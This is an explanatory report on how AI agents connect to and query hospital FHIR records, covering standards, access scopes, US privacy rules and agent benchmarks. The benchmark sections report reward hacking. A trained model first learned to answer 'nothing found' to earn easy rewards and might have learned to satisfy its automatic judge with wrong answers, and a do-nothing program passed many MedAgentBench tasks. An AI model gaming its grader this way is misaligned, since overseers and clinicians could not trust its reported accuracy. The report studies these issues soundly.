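`"HbA1c tests"` names a value set. The author writes the rule for one patient, and the CQL engine applies it to each patient in turn. This avoids the trap in the manager's question, because "latest" automatically means the latest for that patient.

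CQL suits questions that many organisations ask in the same way. NCQA writes its measures in CQL, so an agent that runs a published measure doesn't have to decide for itself whether to count untested patients like D. But not every FHIR server can run CQL. NCQA also reports that many companies certified to calculate its measures don't yet accept FHIR data, so insurers have to convert the data into each company's format first. In July 2026, the SQL on FHIR working group discussed translating CQL into SQL, which would let ordinary databases run it.

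### OMOP

Many research hospitals already have a copy of their records for analysis in a format other than FHIR. One such format, the OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) common data model, is a fixed set of database tables for research. It has separate tables for people, diagnoses, measurements and drug exposures, and it maps local codes to a shared vocabulary. A researcher can write a query once and send it to any hospital that uses OMOP. The community behind it had more than 3,260 collaborators in 80 countries in late 2023, according to Essaid and colleagues.

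For a question about a large population, querying an existing OMOP database may be quickest, because someone has already cleaned and translated the data. But FHIR and OMOP don't record the same things, so converting between them loses details. MENDS-on-FHIR converted OMOP data to FHIR and had to infer the status of each medication order, marking it "stopped" if the OMOP data included a reason for stopping the drug and "unknown" otherwise.

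No order in that data has the status "active". A search for active insulin orders would find none, without any warning from the server, so the manager's count would wrongly include patient C and everyone else on insulin. The MENDS project's choice was reasonable because it didn't need the status field.

### Stale copies

An analytic database is only as current as its last update. Boston Children's Hospital refreshes its database every quarter, and each refresh takes four to six weeks, so the newest data can be more than four months old just before the next refresh is ready.

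The four diabetic patients show how this can affect an answer. Suppose the hospital exported its data in July 2026. Patient A's latest result would be the 9.8% from February, and patient B's would be the 8.1% from January. The query would return the correct total, one, but would count A instead of B. The error might not matter for an annual report, but if the manager used the list to invite patients for treatment, the letter would go to the wrong person.

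More frequent updates would help. In principle, a program can use `_since` to fetch only what changed after the last export, and the server can list deleted resources. Boston Children's Hospital instead exports everything again each time, because Epic doesn't supply the date when each resource last changed. Filtering by creation date would miss old records that arrive late from other organisations, sometimes a year after the event. Epic also changes how it converts its records to FHIR, so resources from an earlier export may no longer match what the server would return now.

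Changes in group membership cause a similar problem. If a patient joins the diabetes group in November, an export with `_since` set to October may leave out all of that patient's results from before October. HL7 recommends comparing the old and new membership lists and requesting a full history for anyone new.

### The case for keeping the FHIR server

Gulden and colleagues see good reasons to keep the FHIR server as the main way into clinical data, even when there is a fast analytic copy. They argue that in many hospitals the server's access control, logging and safe updates matter more than speed. For instance, the server can hide mental health records from some users.

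Most of that protection ends once the data is exported. The server can check that a program may export the diabetes group, but it has no record of who later opens the files or queries patient B's results. HL7 warns that the file server is a particularly attractive target for attackers. The hospital can add permissions and logs to its analytic database, but it has to rebuild the rules there and update them when the originals change. The provider in NCQA's case study had to build filters for sensitive data before going live, because US states have different rules on subjects such as reproductive health.

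Sharing only aggregate results limits the exposure of patient data. *Cumulus* describes a network of five American healthcare organisations that each ran the same queries on their own exported data and sent only aggregate results to Boston. The shared dashboard didn't require any patient's record to leave its organisation, but each site still had to protect a second copy of its data.

Querying the FHIR server makes the most sense when someone will act on the answer for a particular patient, because the data is current and the access rules are already in place. It makes much less sense for the manager's total, because last night's export would usually be recent enough and the server can't do the calculation through search. The manager could also use both, finding likely patients in the analytic copy and then having a program check each one's latest HbA1c and insulin orders on the live server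 before anyone sends a letter. That check would remove patient A from a list based on the July export, but it wouldn't add patient B, whose high result came after the copy was made.

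## How agents connect to health records and what they may read

An agent that checks patient records on a hospital's live FHIR server needs a connection to the server and permission to read them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to provide the connection. SMART on FHIR, a framework for authorising apps, handles the permission.

### One request from agent to record

Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether patient B's latest HbA1c was over 9%. The model writes a tool call, and the software around the model sends it to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. In shortened form, the message might be:

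```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "latest_result",
    "arguments": { "patient": "b", "code": "4548-4" }
  }
}
```

The MCP server turns this into an ordinary FHIR search:

```
GET /Observation?patient=b&code=LOINC|4548-4&_sort=-date&_count=1
Authorization: Bearer [access token]
```

The MCP server got its temporary access token earlier from an authorisation server, which checked the doctor's login and decided what the agent could read. The FHIR server checks the token on every request. If the token covers the data, the FHIR server returns the 9.6% result from August and logs the access. The MCP server passes the result to the model, which compares it with 9% and answers.

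Developers should keep the token out of the model's context window, because the model never needs it and anything in the context window can end up in an answer.

The log is most useful if it identifies the person who asked. ONC's *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a guide from the US government's health IT office, recommends audit logs that tie each AI request to a user, an agent and an organisation. This is simple when every doctor signs in separately, but if the MCP server uses one shared account, the hospital's log shows that account for every question.

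Separate sign-in is already in use. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes how a hospital's Epic team enables OpenAI's app, an administrator enters the address of the hospital's FHIR R4 server, and each clinician then signs in with their own Epic account. The plugin can read records but not change them, and clinicians can see only the charts they can already open in Epic.

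### What MCP leaves to FHIR

MCP standardises how an agent finds out which tools a server offers, calls them and gets the results back. A server can also offer "resources", which in MCP means any content a model might read, such as a file. The term is unrelated to FHIR resources.

MCP has no definition of a patient, a blood test or an insulin order. As ONC points out, developers still have to choose the FHIR resources, profiles and value sets, and decide whether the agent may only read data or also change it. Two MCP servers for the same hospital can therefore offer very different tools:

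| Tool | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| `get_observations(patient)` | Every Observation for that patient |
| `search(type, filters)` | The results of whatever search the model writes |
| `latest_result(patient, code)` | One result |

With only the first tool, even an excellent model has to fetch whole resources. The second gives the model more freedom but requires it to handle all the differences between FHIR servers. The third is the safest for the doctor's question, but someone has to build a similar tool for each kind of question.

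On an April 2026 call covered in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the developer Hari Kolasani presented an MCP server that connects any agent to any record system with a FHIR R4 interface. The American vendor athenahealth has announced an MCP server that gives authorised agents access to a patient's data, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

HL7 doesn't appear to have a specification for how agents connect to records. Its closest project is AI Transparency on FHIR, a draft guide for marking data that AI has influenced. The data is marked with security labels on the resource itself and with Provenance, a resource type that records where data came from. The labels could help an agent tell a doctor's diagnosis from one that another AI system suggested, but they don't control which records the agent can read. Health Samurai hosted a walkthrough of the guide in August 2026 that included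 a live rollout in German outpatient care.

### SMART on FHIR and scopes

SMART on FHIR builds on OAuth 2.0, the web standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. The app asks for "scopes", short strings that each name a kind of data and what the app may do with it. HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines three levels of access:

| Scope begins with | Whose data it covers | Typical use |
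|---|---|---|
| `patient/` | One selected patient | An app opened from a patient's chart |
| `user/` | Everyone whose records the signed-in user may see | A tool for a doctor or manager |
| `system/` | Whatever the hospital has approved for that program | Overnight reports and bulk export |

This scope, with the category's full web address left out, is for laboratory results:

```
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
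```

The letters `r` and `s` allow reading and searching. (The others are `c`, `u` and `d`, for creating, updating and deleting.) The part after the question mark is an ordinary FHIR search filter. An agent with this scope for patient B can read all of B's laboratory results, but it can't read B's blood pressure readings or drug orders, or anything about patient C.

The agent could therefore answer the doctor's HbA1c question but couldn't check whether B takes insulin. It would need `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` to check that, plus permission to read Medication resources if the hospital stores drug names there.

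A filtered scope depends on how the hospital labels its data. The category is optional in base R4, so this scope hides an HbA1c result that has no category. A filtered scope can also reveal more than expected because, according to HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, it covers every matching resource, even one that also belongs to other categories.

A hospital might want a scope that covers only the codes in its diabetes value set. SMART's syntax allows this, but HL7 considers the use of value sets, chained searches and `_filter` in scopes experimental, even on servers that support them.

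The scope `patient/*.rs` covers every resource type, including any the server adds later. If a patient approves it while the server holds only names and addresses, the app could later gain access to genetic data. HL7 advises developers to request only what their app needs.

A scope can't give an app more access than the user or program already has. If a scope allows a search but the hospital's rules hide some of the records, the server can leave them out and still return a normal success code. Suppose those rules hide patient C's insulin order from the diabetes manager. An agent working with the manager's permissions finds no insulin order for C, adds C to the count and reports two patients instead of one. FHIR and SMART have no standard way to describe these rules, so the agent can't work out what is missing.

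### From one patient to a population

When an app gets a `patient/` scope, the record system has to limit the app's access to one patient. If the model makes the common mistake of writing the wrong patient identifier, the server won't return the other patient's chart. But an app with only this scope can't answer the manager's question.

A `user/` scope allows the question but doesn't distinguish between reading one record and reading thousands. HL7's example for `user/Observation.rs` is a feed of new lab results across a patient population, and the same scope lets a doctor's agent look up a single test. A doctor with access to every chart might open 30 in a day, while an agent with the same permissions could go through thousands overnight. The hospital has to limit how much the agent reads in other ways, such as capping the number of requests or offering only tools that accept one patient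 at a time.

With a `system/` scope, no user needs to be present. As Mandl and colleagues describe for bulk export, the program signs its token request with a private key, and the authorisation server checks the signature and issues a short-lived token. The hospital sets the limits in advance and could, for example, restrict an insurer's program to that insurer's members.

A `system/` token suits a scheduled report better than an agent that answers questions from many people, because the FHIR server applies the program's permissions, not those of the person asking. Unless the developers add their own checks, a receptionist could get an answer based on records they aren't allowed to open.

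SMART also has no scope for counting patients without reading their records, because permission to search includes permission to receive the matching resources. To give the manager one number, the agent needs access to the diagnoses, test results and drug orders of 20,000 people.

Developers can add a stricter rule themselves. According to Health Samurai, Ilya Beda demonstrated a search tool for the record system Beda EMR in which an agent turns a plain-English request into a FHIR search but never receives patient data. The agent's own searches return only counts, and the system's access policies block it from the records.

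Counts can still reveal private facts. If an agent searches for patients with a certain name, birth date and diagnosis, a count of one may confirm that a particular person has that diagnosis. A system that allows only counts should refuse to report very small ones, or at least restrict who can ask for them.

### The minimum necessary rule

The main US health privacy law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Its Privacy Rule requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to use, share and request only the minimum patient data necessary for the purpose. Exceptions include requests by healthcare providers for records to treat a patient, and patients getting their own data. A hospital's policies can still give its own treating staff access to the full chart.

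The doctor's question is part of treatment, so fetching all of patient B's Observations is unlikely to break this rule if the hospital's policy allows it. The manager's count normally falls under what HIPAA calls "health care operations", which the rule covers. The rule also forbids using or requesting a patient's entire medical record without a specific justification. Running `$everything` on 20,000 patients to produce one number would be hard to justify.

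Even fetching a single resource type can return far more data than the question requires. By the earlier estimate, about 96% of the Observations for the manager's patients aren't HbA1c results, and some of those may be sensitive, such as pregnancy tests and drug screens. A query for only HbA1c results would leave the other Observations on the server.

HIPAA sets no numerical limit, so whole-resource retrieval isn't automatically illegal. A hospital with many local codes could reasonably argue that a narrow search would miss some HbA1c results. That might justify letting a program on the hospital's own computers search all the laboratory results, but it's a much weaker reason to send them all to a language model, especially one run by an outside company.

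The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a revised Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026) reports that the revision adopts many changes HHS proposed in January 2021, with modifications, and makes it easier to share data for care coordination. The 2021 proposal included a new exception to the minimum necessary rule for coordinating an individual patient's care, but not for work on whole populations. Even if HHS kept that exception as proposed, it wouldn't cover the manager's count.

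The revision also cuts the time that hospitals and other providers have to answer patients' requests for their own records from 30 days to 15, with one extension allowed (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Providers must comply within 240 days of publication, by mid-July 2027. The rule also defines "personal health applications", which patients control themselves. A patient could use an agent of this kind to fetch their whole record, because the minimum necessary rule doesn't limit what patients can get about themselves.

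### Laws that require FHIR interfaces

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires certified health record software to have an API that gives access to all of a patient's electronic data "without special effort". In 2020, ONC specified two interfaces to meet this requirement, SMART on FHIR for individual patients and bulk export for populations. Certified software had to support both by 2022, as Mandl and colleagues explain. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

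ONC calls this requirement "Standardized API for patient and population services". A vendor can comply by supporting bulk export, even if the export takes weeks. The software doesn't have to answer population questions directly.

In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule known as HTI-5, which removes 14 of its 60 health IT certification criteria and revises seven others, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect in late December. ONC says in the rule's text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that the cuts are aimed largely at older criteria that don't involve FHIR. The rule doesn't list the patient and population API among the criteria it removes or revises, so that requirement appears to remain.

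ONC also describes HTI-5 as a foundation for future FHIR requirements. It wants interfaces that perform better, cover more data and let programs do more than read records. It names MCP as a newer standard that developers could combine with FHIR, but doesn't require anyone to support MCP.

ONC postponed a change that may matter more for agents, one that would have made it harder to refuse a request simply because it came from an agent. US rules against "information blocking" restrict when software vendors and healthcare providers can interfere with access to electronic health data. The December 2025 proposal for HTI-5 would have clarified that "access" includes access by automated systems such as AI agents. ONC deferred its information-blocking changes after objections from groups such as the EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors and welcomed the delay.

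The European Health Data Space has separate rules for care and for purposes such as research and policymaking. So far it names only FHIR R4. Researchers will need a permit from a public body and will work in a secure environment from which they can take only anonymous results. Most of these research rules apply from March 2029.

### Epic's plans for 2027

Epic plans to support MCP in both directions in 2027. Outgoing connections will let agents built in Epic use outside tools and data, and incoming connections will let outside agents use functions in Epic. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with other companies, announced the incoming connections at a conference in Las Vegas on 18 November 2026. She didn't say which month they would be released or which functions they would offer.

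More is known about outgoing connections. In October, Epic launched "Connectors", which link outside apps to Epic's AI tools and to agents that hospitals build, according to *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026). Epic says developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through its online marketplace from March 2027.

Outside agents can already read Epic records through FHIR, as OpenAI's plugin does. Incoming MCP would be a bigger change if Epic used it to offer functions that its FHIR interface lacks, such as grouping patients or running a saved report. Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health doubted that the protocol alone would help much. "MCP is just an API," Keeler said at the conference, arguing that it would have the same limits as the functions behind it. Keeler added that software that operates a record system's screens,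 as a person would, can sometimes do more than an API allows. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run.

The speakers also disagreed about who controls access. The news outlet STAT had reported complaints from developers and hospitals that struggled to get access or help from Epic. Howard said patients and health systems choose which apps connect, and that Epic only supplies the technology. Papajani said developers can use Epic's public resources without its approval. Keeler acknowledged improvements to Epic's developer programme but said some developers still worry about the intellectual property terms.

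Hospitals choose their apps, as Howard says, but Epic has a lot of influence over what those apps can do. For example, a hospital can approve an agent for its diabetes programme, but Epic's limits on bulk export can prevent the agent from getting the data in a reasonable time.

Conference participants also discussed who should pay as agents send more traffic to record systems. ONC's 2020 rule let vendors charge hospitals for the cost of using certified APIs, but vendors could charge app makers only for extra services. It's unclear whether those limits would apply to an MCP connection, which ONC doesn't require. The bill could vary enormously with how an agent searches, because retrieving whole resources takes far more requests than a targeted query.

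## Agents that fetch resources and compute the answer

Agents that retrieve whole resources have to work out the answer from everything they fetch. The better ones write short programs to filter and count the data, because there is often too much for the model to read. The main test of this approach is FHIR-AgentBench, by Lee and colleagues. The best agent in that study answered half of the questions correctly. Knorr and colleagues later trained a small model that scored 77% on part of the benchmark.

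### Questions and answers in FHIR-AgentBench

The 2,931 questions come from EHRSQL-2024, which draws on what more than 200 healthcare professionals wanted to know from hospital records. Examples include when a patient last had a phosphate test and whether a patient received any diagnosis at their first hospital visit. Each question comes with a SQL query that computes the answer from MIMIC-IV, the records from the Boston hospital.

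EHRSQL-2024 uses a tidied copy of those records, with shifted dates and all text in lower case. Lee and colleagues restored the original dates and spellings, so "lorazepam" might become "LORazepam", and reran the SQL on the original database to get each answer. They then changed each query to return every row used to produce the answer, and looked up the FHIR resource for each row. The benchmark lists the correct answer and the resources an agent needs to find it.

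Four in five questions need at most two resources. The rest need about 70 on average, and the maximum is 2,257. For about 24% of questions, the patient has no matching record and the right answer is "none", zero or no, so an agent that always reported finding nothing would get those questions right.

Agents answer in ordinary sentences, so Lee and colleagues used a language model, o4-mini, to grade the answers. People checked 500 of its grades and agreed with 97% of them.

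### Precision and recall

The resource lists let evaluators score the search separately from the answer. Recall is the share of needed resources that the agent fetched, and precision is the share of fetched resources that were needed.

If a doctor asks for patient B's latest HbA1c and the agent fetches all 522 of B's Observations, recall is 1 because the right one is among them, but precision is 1/522, or about 0.002. When no resources match a question, an agent scores 1 on both measures if it fetches nothing, and its precision is 0 if it fetches anything.

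Fetching by type has low precision by design, because a request for all of a patient's Observations returns many that are irrelevant to the question.

### Five agent designs

Lee and colleagues built their agents from three tools. The first runs FHIR searches that the model writes, with any filters. The second fetches all resources of one type for one patient, or a single resource by its identifier. The third runs Python code that the model writes. Some agents had to retrieve everything in a single pass, while others could look at the results and try again.

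These are the results for o4-mini:

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, writes FHIR searches | 0.46 | 0.43 | 25% |
| Single pass, fetches by type | 0.41 | 0.58 | 22% |
| Single pass, fetches by type, runs code | 0.41 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Several steps, fetches by type | 0.33 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Several steps, fetches by type, runs code | 0.35 | 0.68 | 50% |

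Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 44% and 47% with the last design. The design affected scores much more than the model did.

The agents that scored 50% and 25% differ in more than how they retrieve data, so their scores aren't strong evidence against letting a model write its own searches. The search-writing agent had one pass and no code, and the agent that fetched by type under the same limits scored 22%. Under those limits, all four models scored higher when writing searches (25–32%) than when fetching by type (17–23%). Lee and colleagues didn't test an agent that could write searches, run code and try again, so their results don't show which way of retrieving data is better.

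### Why running code helped

Using code raised the multi-step agent's score from 20% to 50%, although recall fell slightly. The agent found about the same data as before but used it far better.

To find patient B's latest HbA1c among 522 Observations, an agent could run something like this:

```python
results = [o for o in retrieved_resources["Observation"]
           if any(c["code"] == "4548-4" for c in o["code"]["coding"])]
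latest = max(results, key=lambda o: o["effectiveDateTime"])
print(latest["valueQuantity"]["value"])
```

The program goes through every Observation and prints `9.6`. Without code, the model has to read the resources as JSON and keep track of the dates itself. Lee and colleagues limited every model to 32,000 tokens, enough for fewer than 100 average-sized resources.

The scores for different resource types fit this explanation:

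| What the question needs | Multi-step agent without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1% | 37% |
| Drug orders and drugs | 5% | 14% |
| No matching record | 9% | 74% |
| Encounters | 89% | 79% |
| Procedures | 92% | 81% |

Code helped most with questions about Observations, the most numerous resource type, and with questions where the agent had to confirm that no records matched. It lowered scores on questions about Encounters and Procedures. Patients tend to have few of these, so the model can read them directly, and writing a program adds a chance of error. Some agents fetched the right data and then wrote code that crashed.

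The 32,000-token context limit probably widened the gap by holding back the agents without code. But models also struggle to calculate over records even when they find the data easily. *ART* (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both got 100% on 200 plain retrieval tasks. On 200 tasks that required combining values from a 24-hour period, GPT-4o-mini got 28% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64%.

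### Irrelevant resources

Lee and colleagues also looked at questions where the agent had fetched everything it needed, and found that it answered correctly more often when it had fetched fewer unneeded resources. They conclude that irrelevant resources interfere with reasoning about the relevant ones.

That is plausible, especially for agents that read the resources directly. But an agent that fetches by type has low precision mainly when the patient has a lot of data of that type, and questions about those patients may be harder for other reasons. A cleaner test would be to add irrelevant resources to the same question and check whether the answer changes. Even the highest-precision group had many wrong answers, so removing irrelevant data wouldn't prevent all the errors.

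### How the agents went wrong

One question asked how many times a patient had "ostomy (output)" since a certain date. An ostomy is a surgical opening that lets waste leave the body, and nurses record how much comes out. The agent fetched 98 Procedures, wrote code to search them for ostomy output, found none and answered zero. The correct answer was 68. The surgery that creates an ostomy is a procedure, but the hospital stores each measurement of the output as an Observation.

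Another question was when a patient's breathing rate first fell below 23 breaths a minute that day. This agent wrote its own search, for the patient's Observations from that day with the code 9279-1. That is the correct LOINC code for respiratory rate, but the Boston data uses a local code, 220210. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that there was no such observation, although the patient had a rate of 21 at two in the morning.

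A third agent had to count how many times a patient was prescribed famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital visit. It correctly fetched the patient's Encounters and all 77 drug orders. Its code then looked for the drug's name in `medicationCodeableConcept`, but every order used `medicationReference` to point to a separate Medication resource, so the agent answered zero instead of one.

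In all three cases, the search or program ran without an error and the agent took an empty result as the answer. The agent would have found the local code and the separate Medication resources if it had first looked at a few raw records. For the ostomy question, it also needed to search another resource type.

Other answers were too high. One agent counted a patient's haemoglobin tests by matching the word "hemoglobin" and got three instead of two, because it included a result with the same label but a different code. It needed the code that this hospital uses, as did the breathing-rate agent, which missed a result because it relied on a standard code. Another agent was asked how often a patient had come to the hospital in the past year, and counted an outpatient visit that should not have qualified.

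### Training a small model on the task

Knorr and colleagues tried to teach these conventions to a model, Qwen3-8B, through practice. It has eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A hospital can run a model this small on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send records to an outside company.

The agent has two main tools. The first takes a patient identifier and a resource type, fetches everything of that type and stores it in a workspace. For Medications, it fetches the patient's drug orders and follows the references in them. The second tool runs Python on the stored data and gives the model only what the program prints. The model is instructed to print a sample record if the data's layout is unclear. The agent has six turns, each of which is one tool call or the final answer.

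The team trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from a score. They used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts the same question eight times, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ.
2. A larger language model compares each final answer with the correct one. A correct answer in the required format earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
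3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
4. It adjusts the model so that the text it wrote in above-average attempts becomes more likely, and the text from below-average attempts less likely.

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The score applies to the whole attempt, including its tool calls, so nobody has to label the individual steps.

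When all eight attempts at a question are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Two training versions that kept these groups of attempts reached 64% and 62%, while a third that left them out reached 77%.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 39.3% |
| o4-mini | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% |
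| GLM-5 | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 76.7% |

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as the trained model. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored below the 26% that an agent would get on these questions by always reporting that it found nothing. But with five attempts at each question, it answered 47% of them correctly at least once, so training had some successes to build on.

The model learned to report that nothing matched before it learned much else, probably because that was the easiest way to earn a reward. Later, its scores rose on questions that needed data but fell somewhat on questions where nothing matched.

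Most of the remaining errors involve references. The tool fetches the Medications, but the model still has to match each order to the right one by its identifier, which it can do, but not reliably. The famotidine problem therefore persists in weaker form after thousands of training steps.

### How far the 77% carries

The score comes from 424 validation questions, about a seventh of the benchmark. Knorr and colleagues used the same questions to compare their three training methods, and they report no separate test of the best one. Choosing the best of three methods this way can inflate its score slightly, but not enough to explain a rise from 20% to 77%.

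The physician who checked the automatic judge agreed with 96% of its decisions, but those decisions were on answers from the first training method, which reached 64%. The same judge also gave the rewards during training, so the best model could have learned to give answers that the judge marks correct even when they are wrong. A physician's check of that model's answers would show whether it did.

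A bigger limitation is that training and testing used one server with the same 100 patients. The questions also follow templates, so many of the validation questions probably resemble ones from training. The trained model had thousands of steps to learn that this hospital uses code 220210 for respiratory rate, while the other models had to find it within a few turns. Knorr and colleagues attribute the gain to learning the server's conventions. The result is good evidence that a hospital could train a small model on its own data, but it doesn't show that the model would work at another hospital.

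The comparison models were also relatively weak. Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 3 Flash was its developer's most capable model when the work came out in 2026, and both companies have released better ones since. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) report that another open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 51.5% on a separate set of FHIR-AgentBench questions. Current flagship models may well do better without special training, but these studies didn't test them on FHIR-AgentBench.

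Moll and colleagues also tried specialising a model without changing the model itself. They had it write short instructions based on its own failures, and kept an instruction only if it corrected more answers than it made wrong. This raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 51.5% to 58.2%. Instructions learned on other benchmarks lowered its score to between 46% and 48%, partly because they assumed different tools. Such instructions can therefore lower performance on a different system, even when both systems use FHIR.

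### MedAgentBench

MedAgentBench, from Stanford University, tests a wider range of hospital tasks. Its 300 tasks cover ten categories, such as looking up a test result, recording a blood pressure reading or ordering a drug. The agent reads and changes de-identified records from about 100 patients through a FHIR server, and it gets eight rounds per task.

The best model in the original 2025 test completed 69.67% of the tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026). *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for newer models: 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5.

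These scores should be read with care because many tasks require no action. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) tested a program that finished every task immediately without using a tool, and it passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks in the first two versions of the benchmark. After they removed most of the tasks an agent could pass by doing nothing and corrected some faulty grading, the program's score fell to 8.9%. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.1%.

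Mantravadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, as Knorr and colleagues did, but got a very different result. The model's score rose only from 16.6% to 18.2%. Training on worked examples from a rule-based program raised it to 34.1%.

They attribute this to the tasks. The untrained model failed every attempt at ten of the 19 task types they evaluated, so there were no successes to reward. Some tasks also require an exact code for a drug or service, and a model is very unlikely to guess a long number by trial and error. On FHIR-AgentBench, an agent can look up the codes in the data.

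That explanation makes sense, but Mantravadi and colleagues also trained for only 89 steps, while Knorr and colleagues trained for 3,000. A longer run might have closed some of the gap, though it wouldn't have helped with tasks the model never completed.

### The software around the model

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, runs its calls and decides when to stop. *Medmarks* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 91% when the team behind the second version of MedAgentBench tested it, and 98% when it could keep notes from earlier mistakes. In the harness that Moll and colleagues used, the same model scored 45.5% on the original tasks and 70.5% on the newer ones.

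On the corrected benchmark, a model that Mantravadi and colleagues list as Claude 4.6 scored only 27.6%, mostly because the harness rejected answers in the wrong format.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured this effect by running five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and its fit with each model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results, and no harness was best for every model. A difference of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at reading health records.

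### PhysicianBench

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has much longer tasks, which take an average of 27 tool calls. It adapts 100 tasks from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for written advice. An agent has to find the relevant records, decide what to do, place any orders and write up a plan.

In one sample task that Liu and colleagues published, a patient whose adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones reports worsening fatigue. The agent has to find the current hydrocortisone dose and recent test results, judge whether the dose is high enough, propose a new one and refer the patient to a heart specialist. It passes a task only if it meets all of that task's checkpoints. The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints in total.

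GPT-5.5 did best in the May 2026 results, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, got 18.7%. GPT-5.5 completed only 28% of tasks in all three attempts.

Retrieval failures made up about 12% of the failed checkpoints, and clinical reasoning failures made up half. The 12% may understate retrieval problems, because an agent that misses a drug order may fail later checkpoints as a result, and the grading counts those as reasoning or documentation failures. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described a patient as not taking a type of stomach-acid drug when the chart listed one. GPT-5.5 made two-thirds more tool calls than Claude Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues think the extra calls helped it stay closer to the facts in the record.

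These scores are probably out of date too. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 varied healthcare tasks, includes newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 50.7%, compared with 34.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark doesn't focus on FHIR questions, so its scores can't replace the missing FHIR-AgentBench results, but they suggest how quickly agents are improving at this general kind of work.

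### Finding a record and misreading it

An agent can fetch the right resource and still draw the wrong conclusion. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PatientFlowSynth* with 225 artificial patients. They changed a few records in each patient's chart but kept the question the same. For example, if the question was whether a patient had a vaccine at their last completed visit, the chart might contain a record that a nurse gave it, a record that nobody gave it, both, or neither. The agent had to tell these cases apart and cite the records behind its answer.

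FHIR R4 marks a completed visit as "finished", so a search for visits with the status "completed" fails. When GPT-5.6 Luna was told this, its rate of fully correct answers rose from 41% to 51%. In a second group of patients, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 36% to 80%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear change in smaller tests.

But Luna got worse at recognising when the chart didn't contain enough evidence. It labelled 49% of those cases correctly without the hint and only 29% with it. Without the hint, it had often failed to find the visit and reported insufficient evidence, which happened to be correct. With the hint, it found the visit every time but often misjudged the records, a problem that its retrieval errors had hidden.

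Cuturrufo and colleagues then used records from MIMIC-IV on FHIR to test fuller instructions, which explained how to treat each status, such as that of a result entered by mistake. Luna's score rose from 63% to 97%, and Terra's from 62% to 99%. The team had edited the charts to fit the test, and the instructions contained the same rules that the scoring used, so these figures show how well the models follow rules they are given. A hospital would first have to work out and write down its own rules.

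Real servers also fail sometimes. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) reran 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions with five kinds of fault in the tools that read data, giving 500 tests per model. A basic agent using GPT-OSS answered correctly in 133 of the 500 tests. Extra instructions raised this to 175, and a purpose-built safeguard raised it to 187. The difference between 175 and 187 is too small to show that the safeguard works better than the instructions.

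### One patient at a time

Lee and colleagues left multi-patient questions out of FHIR-AgentBench because of the retrieval delay, and each PhysicianBench task also concerns a single patient. The best agent on FHIR-AgentBench answered half of the questions correctly, but that result doesn't directly show how well an agent would handle the diabetes manager's count.

The agent that Knorr and colleagues trained couldn't attempt that count with its current tools. Its retrieval tool needs a patient identifier, so it can't find everyone with type 2 diabetes. Even with a list of the manager's 20,000 patients, it would need 40,000 calls, one for each patient's Observations and one for each patient's drug orders, and it is limited to six turns.

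A developer could avoid the limit on turns by letting the Python code fetch data in a loop. The program would still download every blood pressure reading and weight along with the HbA1c results, about 10 million Observations by the earlier estimate, when it needs only 400,000.

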